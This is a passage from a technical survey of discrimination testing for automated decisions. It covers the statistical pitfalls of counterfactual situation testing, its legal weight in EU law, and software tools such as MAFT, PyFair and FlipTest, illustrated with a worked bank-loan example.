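CST can raise false alarms even when a rule is counterfactually fair to everyone. Unequal group sizes, chance and mistakes in the causal model can all cause them, and all three mainly affect people near the threshold.

### A fair rule that the test can flag

Suppose a bank's decisions depend on one background factor, U, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among both women and men. Being a woman lowers an applicant's recorded income by a fixed amount, but the bank adds that amount back before it decides. It accepts everyone whose U exceeds 0.5. A woman and her counterfactual have the same U, so they always get the same decision.

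The example uses the loan experiment's 1,712 women, 3,288 men and groups of 15. On average, the search reaches 15/(2 × 1,712) = 0.0044 to each side among women and 15/(2 × 3,288) = 0.0023 among men.

A woman whose U is 0.5025 is just above the threshold. Her control group extends down to 0.4981, and the bank rejects about 21% of its members. The men nearest her counterfactual all have a U above 0.5, so the bank accepts all of them. The gap is 0.21, with a lower confidence limit of 0.04, so it is significant at the 5% level.

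The sign reverses for a woman whose U is 0.4975. The bank rejects 79% of her control group and all of her test group, so she appears to benefit from being a woman. In both cases the bank has used gender only to correct for the penalty.

Larger groups make the problem worse:

| | k = 15 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the search among women | 0.0044 | 0.073 |
| Reach of the search among men | 0.0023 | 0.038 |
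| Largest false gap | 24 points | 24 points |
| Women with a false gap above zero | 7 or 8 | About 125 |
| Of these, women with significant gaps | About 2 | About 100 |

As k rises, the largest gap stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of women to men. But the confidence interval narrows, so more of the false gaps become statistically significant.

If k stays fixed, more data narrows the range of scores affected. With ten times as many applicants and k = 15, the searches reach only 0.00044 and 0.00023. The woman at 0.5025 no longer has any rejected neighbours, and her gap disappears, but a woman at 0.50025 now has the same false gap. As the data grows, the false gap vanishes at any fixed distance from the threshold, but the 7 or 8 women right beside it are still affected.

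Real records have several features, which weakens the effect. If two features are spread evenly and the auditor uses the distance measure from the experiments, the largest false gap is between 8 and 14 points, depending on how the bank weighs the features. In a group of 15, that is one or two people, usually too few to be significant. However, more women would have a small gap.

Unequal search distances are also unlikely to explain why the 44 women passed the check in the loan experiment. Their test groups scored about 35,000 points above the threshold on average, so searching a little further among the men would probably not have found anyone the bank had rejected.

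### Two ways to expose the problem

An auditor can search the same distance in both groups, even if that finds more people in one group than in the other. Within 0.0044 of the woman at 0.5025 there are about 15 women and 29 men, and the bank rejects about 21% of each, so the gap disappears. Setting a maximum distance may not be enough, because the false gap remains if the maximum is 0.0044 but the auditor still takes only the 15 nearest men.

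Equal distances do not help if the women within range are concentrated on one side of the threshold and the men are not. Equal distances must also correspond to equal differences in background factors in both groups. In the earlier example, a man's income was twice what it would have been had he been a woman, so a range of 1,000 in income covers twice as wide a range of background factors among women as among men. An auditor could avoid this problem by measuring distance in background factors.

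The other approach is to run CST on simulated data where the answer is known. The auditor uses the causal model to generate a dataset with as many women and as many men as the real one, applies a rule that depends only on background factors and accepts the same share of people as the real rule, and counts how many women CST flags. Repeating this many times shows how many flags to expect from a fair rule. If a typical run produced 50, finding 44 in the real data would be little evidence of discrimination.

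*Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (2022) is a precedent for part of this check. It proposes a different measure of discrimination and compares it with a nearest-neighbour test that uses groups of 32, on data that contain no discrimination. Simulation would reveal false positives caused by unequal distances, uneven spread or chance, but not errors in the causal model, because that model generates the data.

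### Small groups and intervals with no width

Complainant 44 in the loan experiment shows a weakness of the interval formula. The bank rejected all 16 people in her control group and none of the 16 in her test group, so her gap is 1.00. The formula estimates uncertainty from p(1 − p), where p is a group's rejection rate, and this is zero when p is 0 or 1. Her interval therefore runs from 1.00 to 1.00, which implies no uncertainty even though the two groups contain only 32 people.

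Alvarez and Ruggieri refer readers to exact methods for small samples, which calculate probabilities from the counts themselves, but their experiments use the approximate formula. For complainant 44, a cautious exact calculation puts the lower limit at about 0.59, so her result is still strong but no longer certain.

The choice of method matters more when the bank has rejected only a few people. With 16 people in each group and no rejected men, a gap is significant under the approximate formula once the bank has rejected three women, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, requires five. Fisher's test gives the probability that all the rejected people would be women if the bank had rejected people at random from the 32. The table applies the test to the five women who passed the check and whose individual results Alvarez and Ruggieri published.

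| Complainant | Women rejected, out of 16 | Men rejected, out of 16 | Probability under Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1958 | 2 | 0 | 24% |
| 435 | 6 | 0 | 0.9% |
| 147 | 8 | 0 | 0.12% |
| 2926 | 12 | 0 | 0.0008% |

None of the five verdicts changes at the 5% level, but results for the other women that are based on three or four rejections would no longer be significant.

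### Testing 1,712 women at once

At a 5% significance level, up to one in 20 tests can give a false alarm when there is no real gap. CST tests all 1,712 women in the dataset, so if no gap were real and the test were well calibrated, it could produce up to about 86 false alarms. The actual number would probably be lower, because a woman far from the threshold usually has no gap at all. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 272 significant results at k = 15, but it could explain some.

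Alvarez and Ruggieri correct for repeated testing only when they test the same person for both race and gender, and then they halve the significance level. They do not correct for the number of complainants.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the significance level by the number of tests. This limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole dataset to 5%. With 1,712 tests, each result would need a probability below about 0.003% to be significant. Of the five women in the table, only complainant 2926 would still have a significant result. In her case, the bank rejected 12 of the 16 women and none of the men, and 12 is the minimum needed for significance when no men are rejected.

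A milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, limits the expected share of false alarms among the people flagged. Its cut-off depends on the number of strong results. If about 270 women qualified, the cut-off would be about 0.8%, which complainant 147 would meet easily and complainant 435 would narrowly miss.

These corrections matter most when an auditor searches a whole dataset for victims. If a woman complains before anyone has analysed the data, and the auditor tests only her case with settings chosen in advance, the auditor runs one test and has nothing to correct. An auditor who tries five values of k and reports the most striking result has run more than one test, even for a single complainant.

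Results for women with similar records are also not independent. Two women with almost identical records share most of their control group, so a few unusual rejections can lead CST to flag both. Ten flagged women with similar records may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

### Errors in the causal model

Better statistical methods cannot correct a test group built around the wrong counterfactual. If the auditor's causal model exaggerates the penalty for being a woman, CST will compare each woman with men whose scores are too high.

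The table shows how Ana's result depends on the total penalty in the loan model, assuming the neighbours' scores are spread evenly within 10,000 points of each centre.

| Penalty in the causal model | Ana's counterfactual scores | Ana's fairness check | Ana's gap | Beth's gap | Carol's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31,000 | 211,000 | Pass | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| 40,000 | 220,000 | Pass | 25% | 100% | 25% |
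| 43,500 | 223,500 | Pass | 42.5% | 100% | 25% |
| 47,000 | 227,000 | Fail | 60% | 100% | 25% |

An error of 3,500 points, about 8% of the penalty, can move Ana's gap from 42.5% to 25% or 60%. At 60%, she also fails the counterfactual fairness check. Beth's and Carol's results don't change, because the men in their test groups stay well above the threshold.

A small error matters first for people whose counterfactuals are close to the threshold. It is less of a problem if a woman's own score is close, because the auditor can observe her score and the scores of women near her. Carol is only 5,000 points above the threshold, but her gap would be the same with any penalty of 5,000 points or more.

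One source of error is a hidden common cause, which influences two features but does not appear in the model. Family wealth, for example, might raise both salary and balance. An auditor who overlooked it might conclude that each extra dollar of salary adds 30 cents to a woman's balance when it adds only 20.

In the loan model this particular mistake would do no harm, because the auditor would also underestimate the direct penalty on balance, at 1,200 instead of 2,700. The two errors cancel out, so both versions reduce a woman's balance by 5,700 in total (0.3 × 15,000 + 1,200, or 0.2 × 15,000 + 2,700). They cancel because the equations are linear and the penalties are fixed. With more complicated equations, they may not.

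A hidden link between gender and the background factors would be more serious. Suppose the bank's advertising attracts women who would have earned 5,000 less than the male applicants even without a penalty. An auditor who compares average salaries would find a difference of 15,000 and treat all of it as a penalty, although the true penalty is only 10,000. The correct total penalty would then be 31,000 points, not 43,500, and Ana's gap would be a false positive.

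Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a way to measure how much damage hidden common causes could do. The strength of such a cause usually cannot be recovered from the data, so their method tries a range of strengths:

1. Fit a causal model with no hidden common causes, and train a predictor that is counterfactually fair under it.
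2. Fit a second model in which the background factors of different features are correlated to a chosen degree.
3. Use the second model to generate counterfactuals, and measure how much the predictor's output changes.

They applied this to predicted grades in the law school data. Unfairness rose noticeably as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, increased only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster again. The researchers suspect that a small flaw in their model caused the first jump and numerical instability caused the second. They found a similar pattern when they used three measures of satisfaction at work to predict health in a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service.

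In both cases the predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, which suggests that an imperfect causal model can still be useful. But Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness slightly differently, by how far their output departed from the fair predictor's. Their results are also averages of squared differences in predicted scores, so they do not show how many decisions would flip near a threshold.

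### When experts disagree about the model

Sometimes the problem is choosing between several plausible models. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, point out that experts may disagree about whether one feature affects another, how much of a feature reflects an underlying quality rather than noise, or which effects are unfair. On the last question, someone who believes in strict meritocracy might say that the hours a student has studied should stay the same in the counterfactual, even if race affected those hours.

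More data will not always settle these disputes. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) explains that two sets of equations can predict the same outcome for every possible experiment but different counterfactuals for the same individual.

Requiring exact fairness under every plausible model is not practical either. Russell and colleagues point out that each new model adds constraints, until the only classifiers left are those that treat everyone the same. They propose letting a person's prediction differ from their counterfactual's by up to a small amount, ε, under each model. On the law school data and on records from COMPAS, they trained classifiers that met this looser standard for 95% of people under two rival models. Accuracy improved as ε increased. But when the prediction is a score, a difference smaller than ε can still change the decision about someone close to the threshold.

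They also argue against averaging over the models, because a prediction that is fair on average may be clearly unfair to a person under one or even all of them. The same reasoning applies to CST, so an auditor could run it under each plausible model and report whether the result holds under all of them. In the table above, Beth's and Carol's results would hold for all four penalties, but Ana's would not.

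Several recent papers build this kind of check into fairness audits:

- *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the single causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which, with a set of graphs that fit what experts know. It reports how much the audit's results vary among them.
- *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) describes a search for slightly altered causal graphs that would overturn a conclusion about fairness. The search can identify two equivalent graphs with different fairness outcomes.
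- *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports how strong a hidden common cause can get before a verdict changes. In one of its examples, the lower confidence limit for the harm was still about 0.21 at the strongest setting, well above the compliance threshold of 0.05.
- *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) concerns advice to individuals on how to reverse a decision, and so needs each person's counterfactual under every candidate graph. It can give some graphs more weight than others.

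Alvarez and Ruggieri treat the causal model as an agreed view of the problem, and they expect stakeholders to raise any missing factor when drawing it up. They argue that once everyone agrees, whether the model is true is a secondary question. They leave the case of several acceptable models to future work.

Agreement would make a result easier to use in a dispute, but it would not make the counterfactuals more accurate. It may also be hard to reach, since the choice of penalty decides Ana's case. The bank would have good reason to argue for 31,000, and Ana for 43,500. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) has a regulator supply the causal graph for protected attributes, which at least avoids leaving it to the two sides.

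Some critics would reject any such model. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue that social categories such as race often cannot be changed in a counterfactual, because it is unclear what would change and whose view of the category should count. They also argue that counterfactual fairness assumes everything else about the person stays the same. Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that a properly specified causal model does change the features that the attribute affects, which answers the second criticism but not the first. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that anyone who uses counterfactuals state these choices openly, which an auditor using CST could do.

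### What a positive result proves in law

Even a sound result does not settle a legal case. In *Proving discrimination*, a seminar presentation by a legal adviser at the General Court of the European Union, Mealha (2026) explains that a claimant must prove a protected characteristic, less favourable treatment or effects, and an apparent causal link between the two. This establishes a presumption of discrimination and shifts the burden of proof to the defendant. These rules ease the claimant's burden but do not remove it.

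Statistics can help to establish the presumption. Mealha lists several points from the case law, including that a difference should be significant and should not reflect chance or a short-term pattern. A smaller difference may also count if it persists. The national court assesses the figures. A statistically significant result from CST addresses whether a gap is due to chance, but not whether it is large enough to matter or has lasted for years. An auditor would need decisions from several periods to show that a gap has lasted.

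The data may be hard to obtain. CST needs the records of many other applicants, and EU anti-discrimination directives give claimants no general right to see such evidence. However, a defendant's refusal to provide it can help establish a presumption of discrimination.

A defendant might also object that the two groups are not comparable. In equal pay cases, the claimant normally has to show that the work was comparable. In CST, the men in the test group usually have higher salaries and balances than the complainant, and a bank could say that it accepted them for that reason. The complainant would have to persuade the court that the causal model makes these men the right comparison. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Alvarez and Ruggieri concede that every test relies on a value judgement about who counts as similar, so no one can present a test as unbiased.

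If the court accepts the presumption, the bank can still try to justify its rule, as long as the case concerns indirect discrimination. In principle, direct discrimination cannot be justified. The line between the two is disputed, and some scholars argue that a model that can infer a person's gender discriminates directly even if gender is not an input.

The justification can change which differences count. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar defence in American law, where a bank might show that business necessity requires it to consider salary. The regulator could then make salary an "allowed" variable and keep it fixed when changing gender. In the loan model, only the direct penalty of 1,200 on balance, worth 6,000 points, would remain. Beth and her counterfactual would both be rejected, and within 10,000 points her gap would fall from 100% to 5%. Ana's gap would fall to zero, and Carol's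 would stay at 25%. If the regulator also allowed balance, all three gaps would disappear.

Carol's gap is the hardest of the three to dismiss as an error in the causal model, but her legal position is the least clear. She got her loan, as did the 44 women in the loan experiment, and it is uncertain whether a smaller margin would count as less favourable treatment or effects. Her result may be more useful to the women near her whom the bank rejected, since an auditor could test each of them as a complainant.

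### Testing data already known to be biased

In most real applications, CST looks for the effects of a protected attribute on records that people already suspect are biased. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that using it in such settings "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy". If the causal model is built on the assumption that women earn less because they are women, and the bank relies on salary, a positive result may seem inevitable.

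They give two answers. First, the bank can still justify its use of salary and balance, and indirect discrimination law exists to deal with apparently neutral rules that perpetuate existing disadvantages. Second, they argue that even if the bank wins, the test has shown that the bank relies on information that is not neutral. They add that biased data do not guarantee a positive result, because the result also depends on how much weight the decision-maker gives to the affected features.

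These answers justify running the test, but they do not show how much a positive result adds to the auditor's initial assumptions. The loan experiment is somewhat reassuring because CST flagged only 420 of the 1,712 women at k = 15, even though the simulation penalised all of them.

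## Tests that change only the protected attribute

Software engineers usually test a classifier for discrimination by changing an applicant's gender or race, leaving the rest of the record alone, and checking whether the decision flips. This requires neither a causal model nor real applicants, so a program can generate many records and search for ones where the decision flips. The results can contradict those of a counterfactual fairness test, which also changes the features that gender or race has influenced.

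### From random sampling to guided search

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, call a record x an individual discriminatory instance if there is another possible record x′ that meets three conditions:

- x and x′ have the same value for every non-protected attribute.
- They differ in at least one protected attribute.
- The model makes different decisions about them.

THEMIS, a tool from 2017, looked for decisions that flip when only the protected attribute changes. It sampled records at random, which is slow when flips are rare. ADF, from 2020, sped up the search by using the model's gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each feature changes. EIDIG, from 2021, made ADF faster by carrying over part of the previous step's direction and recalculating gradients less often. ADF and EIDIG both need access to the inside of the model.

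MAFT needs only the model's outputs, including how confident it is in each decision. It estimates the gradient by raising one feature at a time:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)] / h

Here f is the model's output and x + h·eᵢ is the record with feature i raised by h. Wang and colleagues recommend setting h to 1, which is the smallest possible change in their data because they converted continuous features such as age into categories.

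The first phase is a global search for seed cases:

1. Divide the dataset into four clusters of similar records, and take starting records from each cluster in turn.
2. Create every version of the record that differs only in protected attributes. If any version gets a different decision, save the record as a seed and move on to the next one.
3. Otherwise, pick the version whose output differs most from the original's, and estimate the gradient for both.
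4. Move each non-protected feature one step in the direction that makes the model less confident in its current decision, provided that this direction is the same for both versions.
5. Return to step 2, for up to 10 rounds.

The second phase explores the area around each seed. The program changes one feature by a single step in a random direction, and favours features that have little influence on the output. If changing the protected attribute still flips the output for the new record, the program saves the record and continues from there. If not, it goes back.

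For example, suppose the bank in the loan model corrects for the penalty by adding 43,500 points to every woman's score. Ana, with a salary of 80,000 and a balance of 20,000, now scores 223,500. The same record with the gender changed to male scores 180,000. Both scores are below 225,000, so the bank rejects both and there is no flip. A higher salary or balance would make both rejections less certain, so the program raises both features. If each step is 1,000 dollars, the new record scores 229,500 as a woman and 186,000 as a man. The bank accepts the woman and rejects the man, so this record becomes the program's first seed. In the second phase, the program would change salary five times as often as balance, because a dollar of salary has a fifth of the effect on the score.

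Wang and colleagues ran MAFT on neural networks for seven datasets, with up to 1,000 starting records and 1,000 local steps from each seed. MAFT found 14.7 times as many flips as AEQUITAS, an earlier tool that also needs no access to the model's internals. Its count did not differ significantly from ADF's or EIDIG's.

These counts mostly reflect how extensively a program searches. With those settings, MAFT could generate up to a million flips for a model trained on the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 people. The count does not measure how many actual applicants the model would treat differently.

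*FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a tool that uses the same two-phase approach inside a programmer's code editor. The tool trains its own small neural network on the data and searches that network for flips, so an auditor would have to check whether the deployed model has them too.

### Why the flips are near the threshold

A decision flips only if the threshold lies between the scores of the two versions, as in the counterfactual fairness check. If the protected attribute has only a small effect on the score, changing it flips decisions only very close to the threshold. The global search works because it moves both versions towards the threshold until one of them crosses it.

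*Latent Imitator* (2023) estimates roughly where the model's decision boundary lies, then generates test cases close to it, where predictions are more likely to flip when only the protected attribute changes. It creates these cases with a generative model trained to imitate real data, so that the invented people look more natural.

Like the counterfactual fairness check, these tests compare two decisions without accounting for margins. Under the corrected rule, changing only Ana's gender does not flip her decision, although it moves her score by 43,500 points. The search finds a flip only by generating a slightly richer hypothetical applicant. The search is therefore better for finding faults in a model than for judging how the model treated a particular person.

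### Opposite verdicts on the same applicant

The bank's original rule passes every attribute-only test, because gender is not one of its inputs. The corrected rule fails. Beth, who has a salary of 90,000 and a balance of 24,000, shows how the verdicts reverse:

| | Original rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Beth's own score | 210,000, reject | 253,500, accept |
| Only her gender changes | 210,000, reject | 210,000, reject |
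| Gender, salary and balance change | 253,500, accept | 253,500, accept |
| Attribute-only test | Pass | Fail |
| Counterfactual fairness check | Fail | Pass |

The same reversal happens for every woman whose salary and balance give her between 181,500 and 225,000 points before the correction.

Developers often retrain a model on the flips they find, labeling both versions of each record with the same decision. If the bank did this until no flips remained, gender would no longer affect the decision about any record, so the correction for Beth would disappear and she would probably fail the counterfactual check again.

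A rule can pass both tests if it ignores gender and uses other features only in a combination that cancels gender's effect on them. In the loan model, one such combination is balance − 0.38 × salary, because being a woman lowers salary by 15,000 and balance by 0.38 times that amount, or 5,700. Beth and her counterfactual both get −10,200. But a bank that ranked people this way would count a high salary against them, which makes little sense for a lender.

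Some software tools change other features along with the protected attribute. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests a hiring program that uses only years of experience and college rank, where a lower rank is better. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to an applicant's college rank. The program hires anyone with a rank of 5 or below, and anyone whose experience minus rank is greater than −5. Someone with 13 years of experience and a rank of 16 has a difference of −3 and is hired. If the same person belonged to the ethnic group with the higher ranks, they would have a rank of 21 and a difference of −8, and would not be hired.

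A test that changed only ethnicity would detect no problem, because the program never uses ethnicity. When the researchers changed college rank along with ethnicity, the decision flipped for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants. They then trained a decision tree to describe where the flips occurred. One of its rules covered 301 applicants with ranks between about 14.6 and 17.3 and 12 to 15 years of experience. In this narrow band, the decision threshold falls between the two versions of each applicant. An earlier tool, AFT, which learns from single decisions instead of pairs, found none of the 2,250.

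Akash and colleagues knew how ethnicity affected college rank because they used a program that generated the applicants. For neural networks trained on real data, their method usually keeps other features fixed and changes them only when logically necessary, such as from "husband" to "wife". That avoids impossible records but does not correct for the effect of gender on salary.

### Proving that no flips exist

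Searching can reveal flips but cannot show that there are none. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) presents PyFair, a tool that can sometimes do both. Concolic testing runs a program on a real input, records the conditions that determined its path through the code, and uses a constraint solver to find an input that would take a different path.

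PyFair joins two copies of a neural network that share the non-protected inputs but have separate protected ones. The combined network returns 1 if the copies' decisions differ, so any input that produces a 1 shows a flip. If PyFair explores every path without finding such an input, it has proved that no flip exists, provided that its mathematical description of the model and the allowed inputs is exact.

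The researchers first tested 25 networks using PyCT, the search program that PyFair builds on. PyCT found flips in 23 of them, while Fairify, an earlier verification tool with a limit of 30 minutes per network, found flips in 19. Random sampling can miss rare flips. Four of the networks, trained on bank marketing data, had a flip rate of 0% on randomly sampled inputs, but PyCT found flips in all four.

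PyFair also tested networks retrained with other researchers' methods to reduce discrimination. In random checks, the original network had a flip rate of 9.33%. Retraining with cases from ADF lowered it to 2.61%, and two versions of EIDIG lowered it to 1.00% and 1.24%. PyFair still found flips in all three retrained networks.

Proving fairness was harder. The researchers made five networks fair by removing the influence of age on the output, but PyFair could verify only two of them within 30 minutes. Huang and colleagues call the flips they search for "counterfactual" unfairness, although the two versions of a person differ only in protected attributes. A network that ignores age could pass this kind of verification and still violate Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness, as the bank's original rule does.

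### Using causal knowledge to guide the search

A tool can use a causal graph without adopting a causal definition of fairness. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) introduces CausalFT, which estimates a causal graph from the training data and picks the non-protected feature that the protected one affects most strongly and directly. In a law school dataset, for example, race had its largest direct effect on admission test scores.

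The search starts from pairs of records that may differ in both features, so the starting pairs are more varied. It keeps those two features fixed while it changes the others, which leaves fewer features to search over. At the end, the program looks for real records that can turn each result into a pair that differs only in the protected attribute, and discards results it cannot match.

Du and Chen added CausalFT to six existing search tools. It considerably improved the original tool in 93% of 1,296 combinations of dataset, protected attribute, model, tool and fairness measure. Choosing the extra feature by its causal effect worked better than choosing it by correlation in 64% of cases, with similar results in another 34%.

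The causal graph helps CausalFT find flips faster, but it does not change what counts as a flip. CausalFT would still find no flips in the bank's original rule, even if the graph showed that gender affects both salary and balance.

### Counting how many ways a model treats one person

An auditor can create many versions of an applicant's record by varying race, sex and age together. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, measure how widely a model's outputs vary across these versions. They divide the range of predicted probabilities into bands of 5 percentage points and count how many bands the versions fall into. Their tool, HyFair, uses a solver to find a first violation, then a randomised search to find the record whose versions occupy the most bands.

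Tests of HyFair covered 20 neural networks. In one network, which uses Adult census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, HyFair's solver found 18.6 violations on average, compared with 0.6 for Fairify. HyFair's longer randomised search found 2,245. In about four of these, the most extreme cases, versions of the same person fell into 19 different bands.

HyFair counts a violation when the predicted probabilities for two versions of a person differ by more than 5 percentage points. This can detect a large penalty even when the decision stays the same, as it does for Ana and Carol. But it can miss a borderline person whose probability falls from 51% to 49%, which would reverse the decision if the threshold is 50%.

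HyFair's fairness certifications also call for caution. The researchers treated two bank marketing networks as certified because HyFair found no violations in them, but in their own results Fairify found violations in both. They acknowledge that certification depends on the time limit and the starting points.

They tried to reduce the violations by retraining the networks and by adding rules that refuse an automatic decision in risky cases. According to the paper's overview, this cut violations in the Adult network from 2,245 to about 770. The detailed results show smaller reductions, to 955 with the rules alone, 1,244 with retraining alone and 836 with both. Retraining alone also raised the largest number of bands from 19 to 20. In another Adult network, it increased violations from about 2,070 to 3,090.

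### Finding realistic comparison people without a causal model

Two other methods try to account for gender's influence on other features without a full causal model. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) matches people across groups by optimal transport, which pairs members of the two groups so that the total difference within pairs is as small as possible. It approximates the matching with a neural network because exact matches changed a lot from one sample to another. The flipset is the set of people who receive a different decision from their match.

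In the loan model, this could recover the causal counterfactuals. If background factors have the same distribution in both groups, women's records are distributed like men's, but with 15,000 less in salary and 5,700 less in balance. Pairing every woman with a man who has exactly that much more gives the lowest total cost. Beth's match would earn 105,000 and have a balance of 29,700, so Beth would be in the flipset under the original rule. Ana and Carol would not, because the bank makes the same decision about each of them and her match.

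Like the auditor's causal model, FlipTest can give a wrong estimate of the effect of gender if that assumption about background factors is wrong. Black and colleagues do not claim that a flip proves gender caused the decision. They also warn that a person in the flipset may not be a victim of discrimination, since the difference may be justified.

"FlipTest: Fairness Testing via Optimal Transport" tested its method on Chicago police data, using a model deliberately biased to rely on drug arrests. The model labelled 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had white matches whom it labelled low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it labelled low risk, only four had white matches whom it labelled high risk. To see how many of these flips, or differences in label between matches, might come from errors in the matching, the researchers also matched two samples from the same distribution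 and used a very complex classifier trained on random labels. That produced 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other among 10,000 people, so a large imbalance like Chicago's is unlikely to be noise.

Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, avoid matching people altogether. They train a second model, g, to predict the protected attribute from the other features, then compare its gradient with that of the model under test, f. For a single protected attribute, the model passes at a given record if

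|∇f · ∇g| / ‖∇g‖² ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance. The left side is large when the changes that make a person look more like a man to g also substantially change the output of f.

Because fAux examines the output before anyone applies a threshold, it can detect a penalty that does not change the decision. The bank's score rises at the same rate for everyone, so if g is also linear, fAux would give Ana, Beth and Carol the same result. It would not necessarily recover the full 43,500 points, because it uses the smallest change in a record that would alter the predicted gender, and that change may differ from gender's actual effect on salary and balance.

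Castiglione and colleagues compared the methods on eight artificial datasets with known bias. They scored each method by average precision, which is 1 when a test ranks every unfair case above every fair one. A version of fAux with rescaled gradients scored between 0.82 and 1.00, and FlipTest between 0.43 and 0.88. However, fAux became unreliable when the protected attribute was only weakly related to the outcome in the training data, and it did little better than guessing at the lowest levels of bias.

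### What each test can establish

The table compares these tests with the counterfactual fairness check, situation testing and CST, for a woman as the complainant.

| Test | What changes | What it needs | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-only search | Only the protected attribute, usually in invented records | Access to the model, and often its confidence or gradients | The model uses the attribute in a way that changes the decision for at least one possible applicant |
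| Counterfactual fairness check | The attribute and the features it affects | The model and a causal model | She would have got a different decision, if the causal model is right |
| Situation testing | Nothing in her record; the auditor compares real women and men similar to her | Past decisions and a distance measure | The women were rejected more often than men with similar records |
| CST | The record used to choose the men, which is her counterfactual's | Past decisions, a distance measure and a causal model | Women like her were rejected more often than men like her counterfactual |
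| FlipTest | Her whole record, which her match's record replaces | The model, data on both groups and a distance measure | She and her statistical match get different decisions |
| fAux | Nothing; the auditor compares gradients at her record | The model's gradients and data that include the protected attribute | The model's output is sensitive to features that reveal her gender |

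## Fairness requirements that also cover similar people

The counterfactual fairness check compares an applicant with one hypothetical person. A stricter requirement is that she get the same decision as everyone who resembles either her or her counterfactual. Ehyaei and colleagues defined such a requirement in 2023 and trained classifiers to come closer to meeting it. The loan model violates it for Ana and Carol as well as Beth. A bank that uses a hard threshold can never satisfy it for everyone.

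### Measuring similarity in background factors

The requirement needs a measure of similarity that treats a woman and her male counterfactual as the same person. Ehyaei and colleagues build one in three steps:

1. Replace each recorded feature with its background factor, but keep the protected attribute as it is.
2. Set the distance between any two values of the protected attribute to zero.
3. Measure the distance between people's background factors.

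Carol's background factors are 115,000 and −2,800. Her counterfactual has the same factors, so the distance between them is zero. A man with a salary of 116,000 and a balance of 32,000 has background factors of 116,000 and −2,800, which makes him very similar to her. A man with the same record as Carol is less similar, because his background factors are 100,000 and −4,000.

Without the first step, the man with her record would count as her counterpart. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe such a version of individual fairness, in which a person's counterpart has the same recorded features and differs only in the protected attribute.

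Recorded features can also exaggerate small differences. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) gives an example in which each extra unit of education adds two units of income. A difference of 0.05 in academic talent then produces a difference of 0.05 in education and 0.10 in income. The total of 0.15 exceeds the example's similarity limit of 0.1, although the difference in talent is within it.

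With the measure in place, the people similar to v are all those within some distance Δ of v:

B(v) = { w : d(v, w) ≤ Δ }

If Δ is small, this set consists of the people near v and the people near each of v's counterfactuals. Ehyaei and colleagues then apply the Lipschitz condition to the new measure, so that two people's treatment may differ by no more than the distance between them. They call this CAPI fairness. The name combines "causal adversarial perturbation", their term for the set of similar people, with "individual fairness". CAPI fairness implies counterfactual fairness, because a person and their counterfactual are at distance zero and so must get the same treatment. The reverse does not hold, because a counterfactually fair rule can still treat two almost identical people differently.

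### The unfair area

For yes-or-no decisions, Ehyaei and colleagues define the unfair area as everyone for whom at least one similar person gets a different decision. In the loan model, this area is easiest to see using each applicant's background score, 2.5·U1 + 5·U2, which is the score the bank would give the applicant as a man. It is 223,500 for Ana, 253,500 for Beth and 273,500 for Carol. Suppose two people count as similar if their background scores are within 10,000 points of each other, whatever their gender.

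The bank's original rule accepts men with background scores above 225,000 and women with background scores above 268,500. Between those cut-offs, it accepts men and rejects women. The unfair area also includes a strip of 10,000 points on each side, so it runs from 215,000 to 278,500. Ana is in the lower strip, because the bank accepts a man whose background score is 226,000. Carol is in the upper strip, because the bank rejects a woman whose background score is 268,000.

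Ehyaei and colleagues derive the same shape for any linear classifier and linear causal model with one binary protected attribute. The strips' width depends on Δ and on how strongly the classifier responds to background factors. If similar people could differ by up to 1,000 dollars in each of U1 and U2, each strip in the loan model would be 7,500 points wide (2.5 × 1,000 + 5 × 1,000).

They also propose removing the flips after training. The bank could accept every woman whose own score is above 181,500 and at most 225,000, which would give women and men the same cut-off of 225,000 in background scores. Rejecting the corresponding men would work equally well mathematically, so the choice depends on which direction people prefer. The table compares this correction with the rule discussed earlier, which has a cut-off of 250,000 for everyone.

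| Rule | Background scores where decisions flip | Unfair area | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 225,000 to 268,500 | 215,000 to 278,500 | Ana, Beth and Carol |
| Same cut-off of 225,000 | None | 215,000 to 235,000 | Ana |
| Same cut-off of 250,000 | None | 240,000 to 260,000 | Beth |

Ehyaei and colleagues conclude that a counterfactually fair linear classifier can rely only on features that the protected attribute does not influence. This is too strict, because both corrected rules in the loan model use salary and balance and adjust for gender so that its effects cancel out.

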